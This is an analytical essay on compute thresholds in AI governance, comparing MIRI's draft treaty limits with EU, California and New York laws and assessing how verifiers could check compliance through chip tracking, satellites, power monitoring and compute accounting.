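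A treaty would do better to avoid a relative rule like this, because a second developer could add 30% to a model just under the limit, and a third could add another 30% to the result. The Commission can tolerate this because it's deciding who has to do the paperwork. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer, but that doesn't help if the developers have no agreement.

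Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. At the top of that range, a run using 10²⁴ operations gives the same result as a run from scratch using more than four times as many. The Commission simply adds up operations, so its count would not reflect that the two runs are equivalent.

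They would also take inference into account. By their estimate, using a hundred to a thousand times the usual compute to answer each question can, within limits, make up for about a hundred times less training. A model trained with 10²² operations could then match one trained with 10²⁴ if its owner paid for the extra compute per answer. But nobody knows during training how much inference a model's future users will buy, so inference is difficult to include in a training limit and probably needs its own rule.

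Casper and colleagues also recommend that developers submit an itemised account of each activity, with reasons for every estimate and exemption, as companies do in their financial reports. They would have regulators set a separate cost threshold too, so that the rules apply to a developer who crosses either one. Paying people to write training data takes a lot of money but no compute, while generating it by machine takes a lot of compute but little money. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so a developer could have avoided it by staying below either threshold. A cost threshold looks less useful in an agreement between countries, though, because prices differ and governments can subsidise them.

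### How MIRI chose its numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why its draft treaty sets thresholds at 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The draft also bans post-training above 10²³ operations, including for existing models.

MIRI thinks nobody can work out how much compute a dangerous model needs, whether that model is a superintelligence or an AI that could automate AI research. This would rule out the obvious way to set a limit, which is to stop well short of that amount. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and a loss figure has no practical meaning by itself. A company may know that its next model will predict text 3% better without knowing whether it will be able to design a virus. Researchers can try to link loss to benchmark scores, but then they have to show that the benchmark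 reflects what a model can do outside the test.

Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if an agreement had already stopped that progress. Negotiators would therefore have to set the first threshold without such predictions.

MIRI therefore describes its thresholds as a gamble, and each threshold depends on a different assumption. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only algorithms from before the agreement, so the 10²⁴ limit is safe if nobody can build superintelligence with those algorithms and that much compute. Nobody would monitor runs below 10²², so they could use algorithms developed in secret after the agreement began. The lower threshold is safe if even those algorithms can't produce superintelligence with 10²² operations.

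This explains why there are two thresholds but not why they are a hundredfold apart. One of the estimates MIRI cites is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a factor of 100 represents about four years of progress, so secret researchers would have to get that far ahead before an unmonitored run could match the largest permitted one.

The argument for setting the limit low is that too high a limit may let somebody build a system that nobody can contain, while too low a limit means the world forgoes useful AI until the parties raise it. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It also thought that the frontier models of the time might be close to some dangerous capabilities. Developers could no longer rule out that the models would substantially help novices make biological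 or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up AI research.

The 10²⁴ limit is below the compute used to train models that were already in public use. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been illegal to train. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI set the limit this low because it expects that the dangerous level is higher than anything already built but doesn't know how much higher. Better algorithms would also make a 10²⁴ model trained when an agreement took effect more capable than one trained when it was drafted.

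Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or that its developers could control it, will find these limits far too strict. The case for them depends on how likely and how irreversible the disaster is, and neither has much to do with the number of operations. But the argument about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because anyone proposing 10²⁶ instead also has to explain why a model trained with that many operations would be safe, which scaling laws can't show.

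MIRI offers less explanation for the post-training cap. A separate figure is clearly needed, because many existing models already exceed 10²⁴ and a single cumulative limit would forbid any further training of them. The cap of 10²³ is about 2.5% of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.1% of that used for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule, this much post-training wouldn't count. But their example of large gains from 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute suggests that even MIRI's cap would allow some real improvement. The cap would also have to cover all the post-training a model ever receives, since otherwise a developer could run repeated rounds, each just below the cap.

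### The difficulty of policing a low limit

Low thresholds make an inspector's job harder. MIRI notes that a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000 chips. It chose to give this difficulty little weight, and relies partly on its limit of sixteen chips per cluster. It estimates that a sixteen-chip cluster would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, long enough that somebody might notice, but concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

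The figure of 730 days is correct if the chips run at their full 16-bit speed without interruption:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 731 days

No real training run achieves this. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same run would take about five years. With 8-bit numbers, however, the chips would need only half their peak speed to finish in 730 days, and Scher and colleagues assume the same when they estimate the cost of training runs. Two years is therefore a sensible cautious figure, and a less skilled cheater would probably need much longer.

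The cluster rule does much less to enforce the other two thresholds. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, sixteen H100s pass 10²² operations in 18 days and 10²³ in six months. Efficient 8-bit training would shorten these times to about one week and ten weeks. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that should have had approval, or exceed the post-training cap on a downloaded model, without hiding any hardware. Preventing this with the cluster rule alone would mean lowering the limit to a few chips, which would cover far more owners. Otherwise, enforcement of the lower thresholds would depend largely on honesty and on informants.

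MIRI also wanted a threshold that people wouldn't cross by accident. It judges that hobbyists and other ordinary users won't reach 10²² operations unintentionally. This seems right, since even eight H100s at 40% utilization would have to run for more than a month.

### The thresholds already in law

Existing laws set much higher thresholds and impose duties on developers who cross them instead of forbidding the training. DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI's draft would have banned, used less than half the compute that triggers the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models.

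The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This notice may have to come before training starts, because developers plan their compute use in advance. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

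The EU chose its threshold for a different purpose from MIRI's. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this isn't a fixed level, because the aim is to identify the leading models at any given time. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for finding the ten or twenty most advanced models. A threshold used that way should rise as the leading companies use more compute, but a limit meant to keep everyone below a dangerous capability would have to fall as algorithms improve. A treaty that adopted the EU's figure would therefore be using a number that wasn't chosen to prevent dangerous capabilities.

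By that standard the figure already looks low. Pistillo and Villalobos found about twenty models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It based this number on the compute developers typically use to train models with around a billion parameters. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Compute isn't the only criterion, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

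California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

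These laws can tolerate an imperfect count because their mistakes are fairly easy to correct. A European developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. A ban that is drawn too broadly forbids harmless work, and if it misses a dangerous model, the mistake may be discovered only after someone has copied the weights. A treaty could take its formulas from the EU guidelines, but it would need a smaller margin of error and fewer exemptions, especially for distillation. The table compares the thresholds and shows how long 1,000 H100s, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take to reach each one.

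| Operations | Where it applies | What happens above it | Time for 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft, post-training only | Ban | 3 days |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | Model probably counts as general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 9½ months |
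| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | 8 years |

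## Checking compliance, and how much AI expertise each check needs

Supporters of input limits claim a verifier can check them without expertise in frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors can measure compute through operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. But these are properties of hardware, and most proposed limits also depend on what the hardware is doing.

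Lifland says an auditor has to confirm that the owner uses the visible compute as claimed and that there is no hidden compute. Looking for hidden compute takes almost no knowledge of AI, though the search may still fail. Checking how the owner uses visible compute takes more knowledge the more the rule depends on judging research rather than counting operations.

Checking that a chip contains no hidden circuits takes hardware security specialists, who are scarce, as frontier AI experts are. But the hardware specialists don't need to know how OpenAI trains its newest model, and a government can hire them without recruiting from the companies it wants to inspect.

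### Tracking chip production

A verifier can follow each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. TSMC dominates both the manufacture and the advanced packaging of AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work with today's technology. If it didn't, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

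Governments would still have to set the system up, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes it among the measures that need an early start. The inspectors would need to understand chipmaking, but not how to build a language model. If a factory reported that a third of its chips had failed testing, for instance, they would have to judge whether that was plausible and make sure the rejected chips were actually unusable.

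Deciding which chips to track takes some knowledge of AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could break an agreement with gaming cards or ordinary processors. The main errors will probably come from chips that go missing in transit and chips that left the factory before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that each country's tracking works as described, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's.

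### Counting chips at declared sites

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if the host country allowed it. An inspector has to recognise each model of chip and spot counterfeits, and can then look up the model's speed.

Chips could also report their own location. Each chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its responses would show roughly where it was. No one would have to visit the owner, but the method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The method therefore needs better chip security than exists today.

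Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. This helps a verifier with little expertise, but makes the agreement harder for governments to accept. A government might let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre but not near its intelligence agencies' computers, and sites that inspectors can't enter are a much bigger problem than miscounting. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that intelligence agencies will use AI and that a future treaty may have to cover them.

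### Looking for undeclared sites

States can search for hidden data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. The most visible sign is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled systems, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel. One hundred fit in a shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

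Koopmanschap and Barten rely here on a satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. They admit that this is a single study using public data and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine individually. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

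These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state would find it difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Production figures give a rough upper bound, though not a very reassuring one. If analysts traced as many of the chips produced so far as they could to their owners, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, so no hidden cluster could be much larger than that.

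Whether satellites' detection limit matters depends on the compute threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about three days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. MIRI's sixteen-chip cluster limit is less than a six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

The people who search for hidden data centres are image analysts, electrical engineers and spies. Knowing more about AI would hardly help them, because a small data centre looks like any other building. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put most of the effort into tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, searchers only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began.

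### Six layers of evidence about what chips are doing

The remaining checks cover how known hardware is used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat every layer in place.

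| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view of a chip's work | The verifier has to trust the chip's suppliers, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
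| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total activity, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Needs separate trusted clusters and solutions to several technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
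| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | May need no cooperation from the other side | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little preparation. A whistleblower also provides expertise, since an engineer who worked on a secret training run can explain what it was. But a state can choose the staff for such a project carefully and threaten them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems, mostly in hardware security and computer science.

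Harack and colleagues similarly judged that rules about data-centre computations would be unverifiable if states introduced them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training runs spread efficiently across many small sites. Their scheme mainly uses simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to analyse confidential records.

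More people now work on the problem. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can check AI systems without full access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by co-organiser FAR.AI. The tools still aren't ready to use. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey from 1 December, concludes that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

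Shutting down is the last resort in both Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and MIRI's draft. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the power stays off, which is about the simplest check available. This makes the argument for input limits look stronger than it is in practice, because a verifier can enforce a complete shutdown without much expertise but has more to understand with every activity that the agreement allows to continue.

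### Telling training from inference

An agreement might let companies keep serving customers but forbid all training. To check compliance, a verifier would establish that monitored chips run permitted models and do nothing else. Lui (2026) calls this inference-only verification in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*.

One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the calculated changes to a model's weights, which add up to an enormous amount of data. A chatbot's answers are tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a link to the outside that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. They think this would need only small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would have physical access to the hardware but wouldn't need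 to see any code.

An electrician could check that such a link is in place, but to choose its speed, the negotiators would have to know how little communication a training run needs. That minimum changes as developers improve distributed training, which splits a run across separate sites. The group size also matters because 128 H100s with no outside connection, running at 40% of the usual rated speed, would still reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months.

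Verifiers could also measure electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the supply cable to record the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip the H100 is. The recordings covered 23.4 hours of training, inference and idling. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. This design needs no examples of forbidden training, which helps a verifier who doesn't know what the latest training methods look like.

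The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught, usually within about three seconds, all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work.

If that rate held for every chip at a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips, the verifier would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour and would need some way to combine the signals. A worse problem is that the monitor depends on the original recording. When the recording left out a permitted activity, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely enough to be sure what the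 chips were doing, although watching a chip for a day is much easier than watching it for years.

Cryptographic proofs are a third kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules. The verifier only has to check the mathematics. But a proof about one response does not, on its own, show what other work the same chips did, so the verifier would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

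Even a perfect test for inference could not rule out training, because a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are inference. The verifier therefore also has to know where the outputs go.

### Confirming the size of a training run

A cap on training compute is less burdensome than a ban because developers can keep training, but as Lui points out, it is probably harder to verify. The verifier has to measure how much compute permitted runs use, whereas under a ban it only has to detect forbidden runs.

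The usual proposal is compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of everything its chips do, the verifier tests whether the register is true, and together they show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. How complete the register has to be follows from the size of the cap:

largest tolerable unexplained share = capped operations ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s achieved per chip × seconds)

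The lower the cap on a training run's compute, the more completely a verifier has to account for a site's computing time. A site with 10,000 H100s, each achieving 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, can perform 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, the verifier has to account for only about a fifth of the site's time that year. To rule out a run of 10²⁴, it has to account for more than 99%. At a site ten times as large, ruling out the smaller run would require accounting for more than 99.92%.

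To test the register, the verifier can pick entries at random and rerun the work they record on trusted computers. If it checks a fraction p of the entries and a cheater has falsified k of them, the cheater escapes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Checking one entry in a thousand gives a more than 99% chance of catching a cheater who needs 5,000 false entries, but only about a 10% chance of catching one who needs 100. The register therefore has to divide the work into small pieces, so that cheating requires many false entries.

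This check requires little understanding of AI, because a computer can run the same code on the same data and compare the results without anyone knowing why the model works. Baker and colleagues identify two exceptions. The verifier has to recognise code or data designed to make a false entry pass the test. It also has to estimate how efficiently a declared job should run, since an owner who reports half the achievable efficiency could use half the computing capacity for something else. The companies under inspection employ the people who know best how efficiently chips can run a new kind of model.

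Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes a possible complete system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its AI companies conspire to cheat and the inspecting country wants to steal their secrets. Network taps record the traffic between servers and give the verifier only hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The owner keeps the data. Later the verifier chooses records at random, and the owner has to feed them into a sealed set of computers on site. These computers repeat the calculations and release only an answer in a form agreed beforehand.

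Cankaya wants a system that owners can add to existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1%. These are design goals from a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes in it. The system would also need guards, cameras and random inspections, because nobody can yet make equipment that reliably reveals tampering by a capable state.

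Cankaya doubts that a verifier could catch covert AI work by checking only a model's total training compute or the split between training and inference. The rules Cankaya has in mind include approving each model before use and banning certain uses, and a total can't show whether anyone has broken those. The objection is weaker for a simple cap, which restricts the total itself, but it still matters because a verifier can't trust a total without evidence about the individual jobs behind it. Cankaya proposes recording every pass of data through a model, so verifying even a crude limit could take very detailed monitoring.

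Technical faults would then become a diplomatic problem. Cankaya expects to screen millions of jobs a day, and at an error rate of one in a million, honest owners would fail several checks daily. If inspectors treat each failure as cheating, the agreement will collapse, but if they excuse failures too readily, a cheater can blame the equipment. The parties would need to test the system in advance to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agree on how to investigate a failed check.

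### Compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed plan for checking how companies divide their compute comes from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026 Larsen and Dean proposed that AI companies regularly disclose what share of their compute goes to customers, safety work and improving models, and that an independent auditor check the figures. The plan, designed for companies, has four steps.

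**Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the chip-hours used and the person or account responsible. For research, it also stores the code, the datasets and links to any further jobs or AI agents the work started. For inference, whether for customers or its own staff, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the output later feeds into training. It keeps transcripts unless a customer's contract forbids it, so the auditor has less evidence to check for those customers.

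**Classification.** The company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much of its hardware stood idle. In one example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, and customer traffic that feeds into training brings the capabilities total to 66%.

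**Publication.** The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of around 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. A mislabelled project that used a tenth of that category's compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that used a hundredth would have about a 26% chance.

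**Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it where false statements are punishable, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because a chief executive and board who are liable for the figures will want to know that the figures are right.

Larsen and Dean think this basic method may be good enough for transparency but not for verifying a slowdown. A company that only reports its compute has little reason to distort the figures. Once a cap limits its capabilities research, it gains from every chip-hour it can move into another category, and the company itself produces the logs and labels. Executives might lie, or staff might deceive their managers.

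Larsen and Dean worry most that work can move to compute outside the company's accounts and that reviewers can give borderline projects a favourable label. Either can happen without a deliberate lie. Larsen and Dean would have companies state explicitly that they are doing neither.

Larsen and Dean estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under their proposed 15% cap on capabilities research could be using 21%, or 40% more than its allowance. Under a 5% cap, it could be using 11%, more than double its allowance. The method would therefore suit a loose cap better than a tight one. The 6% figure is also a forecast about a system that nobody has yet tried under pressure, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

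### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Clear cases include training stronger models, testing better algorithms, and generating or filtering data. Research that doesn't clearly belong in another category also counts by default. This default is sensible for an auditor because the company has to show that a project is harmless.

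But somebody still has to decide whether it has shown that. Suppose a team trains a model to notice and report its own mistakes. This is safety research, but a model that catches its mistakes also writes better code. How much the training improves capabilities depends on what currently limits the best models, and hardly anyone outside the leading companies knows that. An auditor may see the code, the data and the chip-hours used, and still be unable to tell what the experiment was for.

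Larsen and Dean acknowledge that there's no crisp definition and that many cases are unclear. They argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use compute from the other categories to improve capabilities substantially. That seems right, but only somebody who understands the research can tell whether this condition holds. Using AI classifiers doesn't avoid this problem, because the verifier would need both a model that understands frontier research and good reason to trust that model's verdicts, and the most capable models belong to the companies being audited.

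Within one country, a regulator could hire people from the industry and bind them to secrecy. This would be much harder between rival countries, because the foreigners most competent to judge an American company's research would probably come from its Chinese competitors, and the company would especially not want them to read its plans. The sealed computers that Cankaya and others propose can let an inspector confirm that a calculation took place without seeing its details, but they help less when the inspector has to read a research project to judge it.

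### Which limits pass

The claim that input limits don't need frontier expertise holds for hardware. It mostly holds for training caps too, provided that specialists set the technical rules and revise them as methods change. It fails for limits on the share of compute that goes into capabilities research. A rule on the age of models falls in between. A verifier can identify a model by comparing its weights with a registered copy, but would still have to judge whether newer models were doing AI research. If the required delay applied to every use of a new model, not just AI research, the verifier could skip most of that judgement.

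A limit can pass this test and still be impossible to enforce today. The table therefore includes a separate judgment on whether rival states could verify each limit in late 2026.

| Limit | What the verifier has to establish | Frontier expertise needed? | Verifiable between rivals now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips switched off | Declared chips have no power, and no large sites are hidden | No | Yes at declared sites |
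| Chips owned or produced | Factory output, chips at declared sites and no large hidden stock | No | Mostly, if inspectors get access |
| Size of unmonitored clusters | No undeclared cluster above the permitted size | No | Partly above about 10,000 H100s; not at sixteen |
| Ban on all training | Known chips run only permitted inference | To set and update the technical rules | No, unless the chips are off |
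| Training cap of 10²⁶ | A rough account of chip time at large sites | Some, to judge efficiency and spot false records | Not yet, but it tolerates large errors |
| Training cap of 10²⁴ | An almost complete account, including small sites | Some, for the same reasons | No |
| Age of models used for AI research | Which models are running and whether they are doing AI research | Yes, unless the rule covers all uses | No |
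| Share of compute spent on capabilities | The purpose of every substantial job | Yes | No |

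## When compute misjudges how dangerous a model is

Even with perfect measurement, a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train, or restrict a harmless one that took a lot.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. A threshold can therefore work even if compute doesn't correctly rank every pair of models by danger. If it blocks some harmless models, the world loses some useful AI, but the threshold still serves its main purpose of preventing catastrophe as long as no model below it can cause one.

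### Hooker's critique

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known version of the proxy objection. The US executive order was then in force, and the EU had just adopted its AI Act. Hooker complained that neither the US nor the EU had justified its choice of threshold, and called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

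Hooker noted that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Hooker credited cleaner data, better post-training and distillation from stronger models. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason at length, search for information or read long documents. If a user gives a model sensitive biological data to read, for example, the risk may rise even though the model's training compute stays the same. A count of training operations also doesn't show whether a developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

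These comparisons use parameter counts, but a compute threshold is set in operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 7 × 10²³ operations. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but its training took only about five times the compute. BLOOM was trained on so few tokens that it took less compute than Llama-3 8B. Some of the small models that surprised people in 2024 were therefore small in parameters but not in training compute.

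The Falcon example still holds after this correction. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, Falcon would have been illegal, while the better model would have needed only approval.

### How well compute predicts general capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and about 45% among models from major developers. Differences between companies explained 14% to 18%, and much of the rest was specific to individual models.

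Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. But among models from the same company and period, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. An efficient model trained with 10²⁴ operations could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10²⁵, though only the inefficient one would exceed the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. On a test of hard mathematics, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

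Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which supporters of thresholds could cite in their favor. Most of a top model's score therefore comes from its enormous training run, but this doesn't mean that people can identify the better of two rival frontier models by comparing their compute.

For a treaty, the best result anyone can get from a given amount of compute matters more than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this as the score that only 2% of models should exceed at each level of pretraining compute, using data from thousands of post-trained models, most with public weights. At 10²⁴ operations, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

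This ceiling tracked training compute much more consistently than the scores of models straight out of pretraining, where a larger run often produced a worse model. On four of the six tests, a ceiling fitted to one group of models also held for the next generation to within two percentage points. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising. A cap on training compute therefore seems to limit what developers can achieve, at least with the methods and testing conditions the study covered.

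A general ceiling is useful because abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its overall capabilities index, though a high figure is expected because the index is built from those same benchmarks. The lowest correlation was only 0.46, so a model's general level is a poor predictor of some skills.

Critics of compute thresholds rarely name a better quantity that a verifier could know before training. Parameter counts are worse, as Falcon and BLOOM show. Pretraining loss may track ability more closely, but nobody can measure it until the run is under way. It also doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues report that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged this weakness when he proposed a limit based on pretraining loss.

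### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The best-known case of a stronger model using less compute is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was better at many useful tasks, including coding, than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released early that year. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute either model took.

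Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training so much more productive that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one that previously needed $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and its competitors were close behind.

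Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI also considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller rival model, Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

These examples show that compute can rank frontier models wrongly when they are within about a factor of ten of each other. A threshold set between the compute levels of two such models would catch the weaker one and miss the stronger. A cap a hundred times below the frontier would stop both, so their ranking wouldn't matter.

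Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary because OpenAI would return to larger runs once it learned to scale up the new methods. Training compute does seem to have grown again. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 10²⁷ operations for the leading models of late 2026. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, also probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, so a limit on all of a company's research compute would probably have counted GPT-5 as the larger project.

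### Specialised models

Compute is least reliable as a measure of danger for narrow scientific tools. A biological design tool learns from protein or DNA sequences instead of text, and may propose a new protein or predict how a virus will mutate. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models for biology, including some general ones. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth as much compute as those for frontier language models, and a single H100 chip could complete the smallest in about four minutes.

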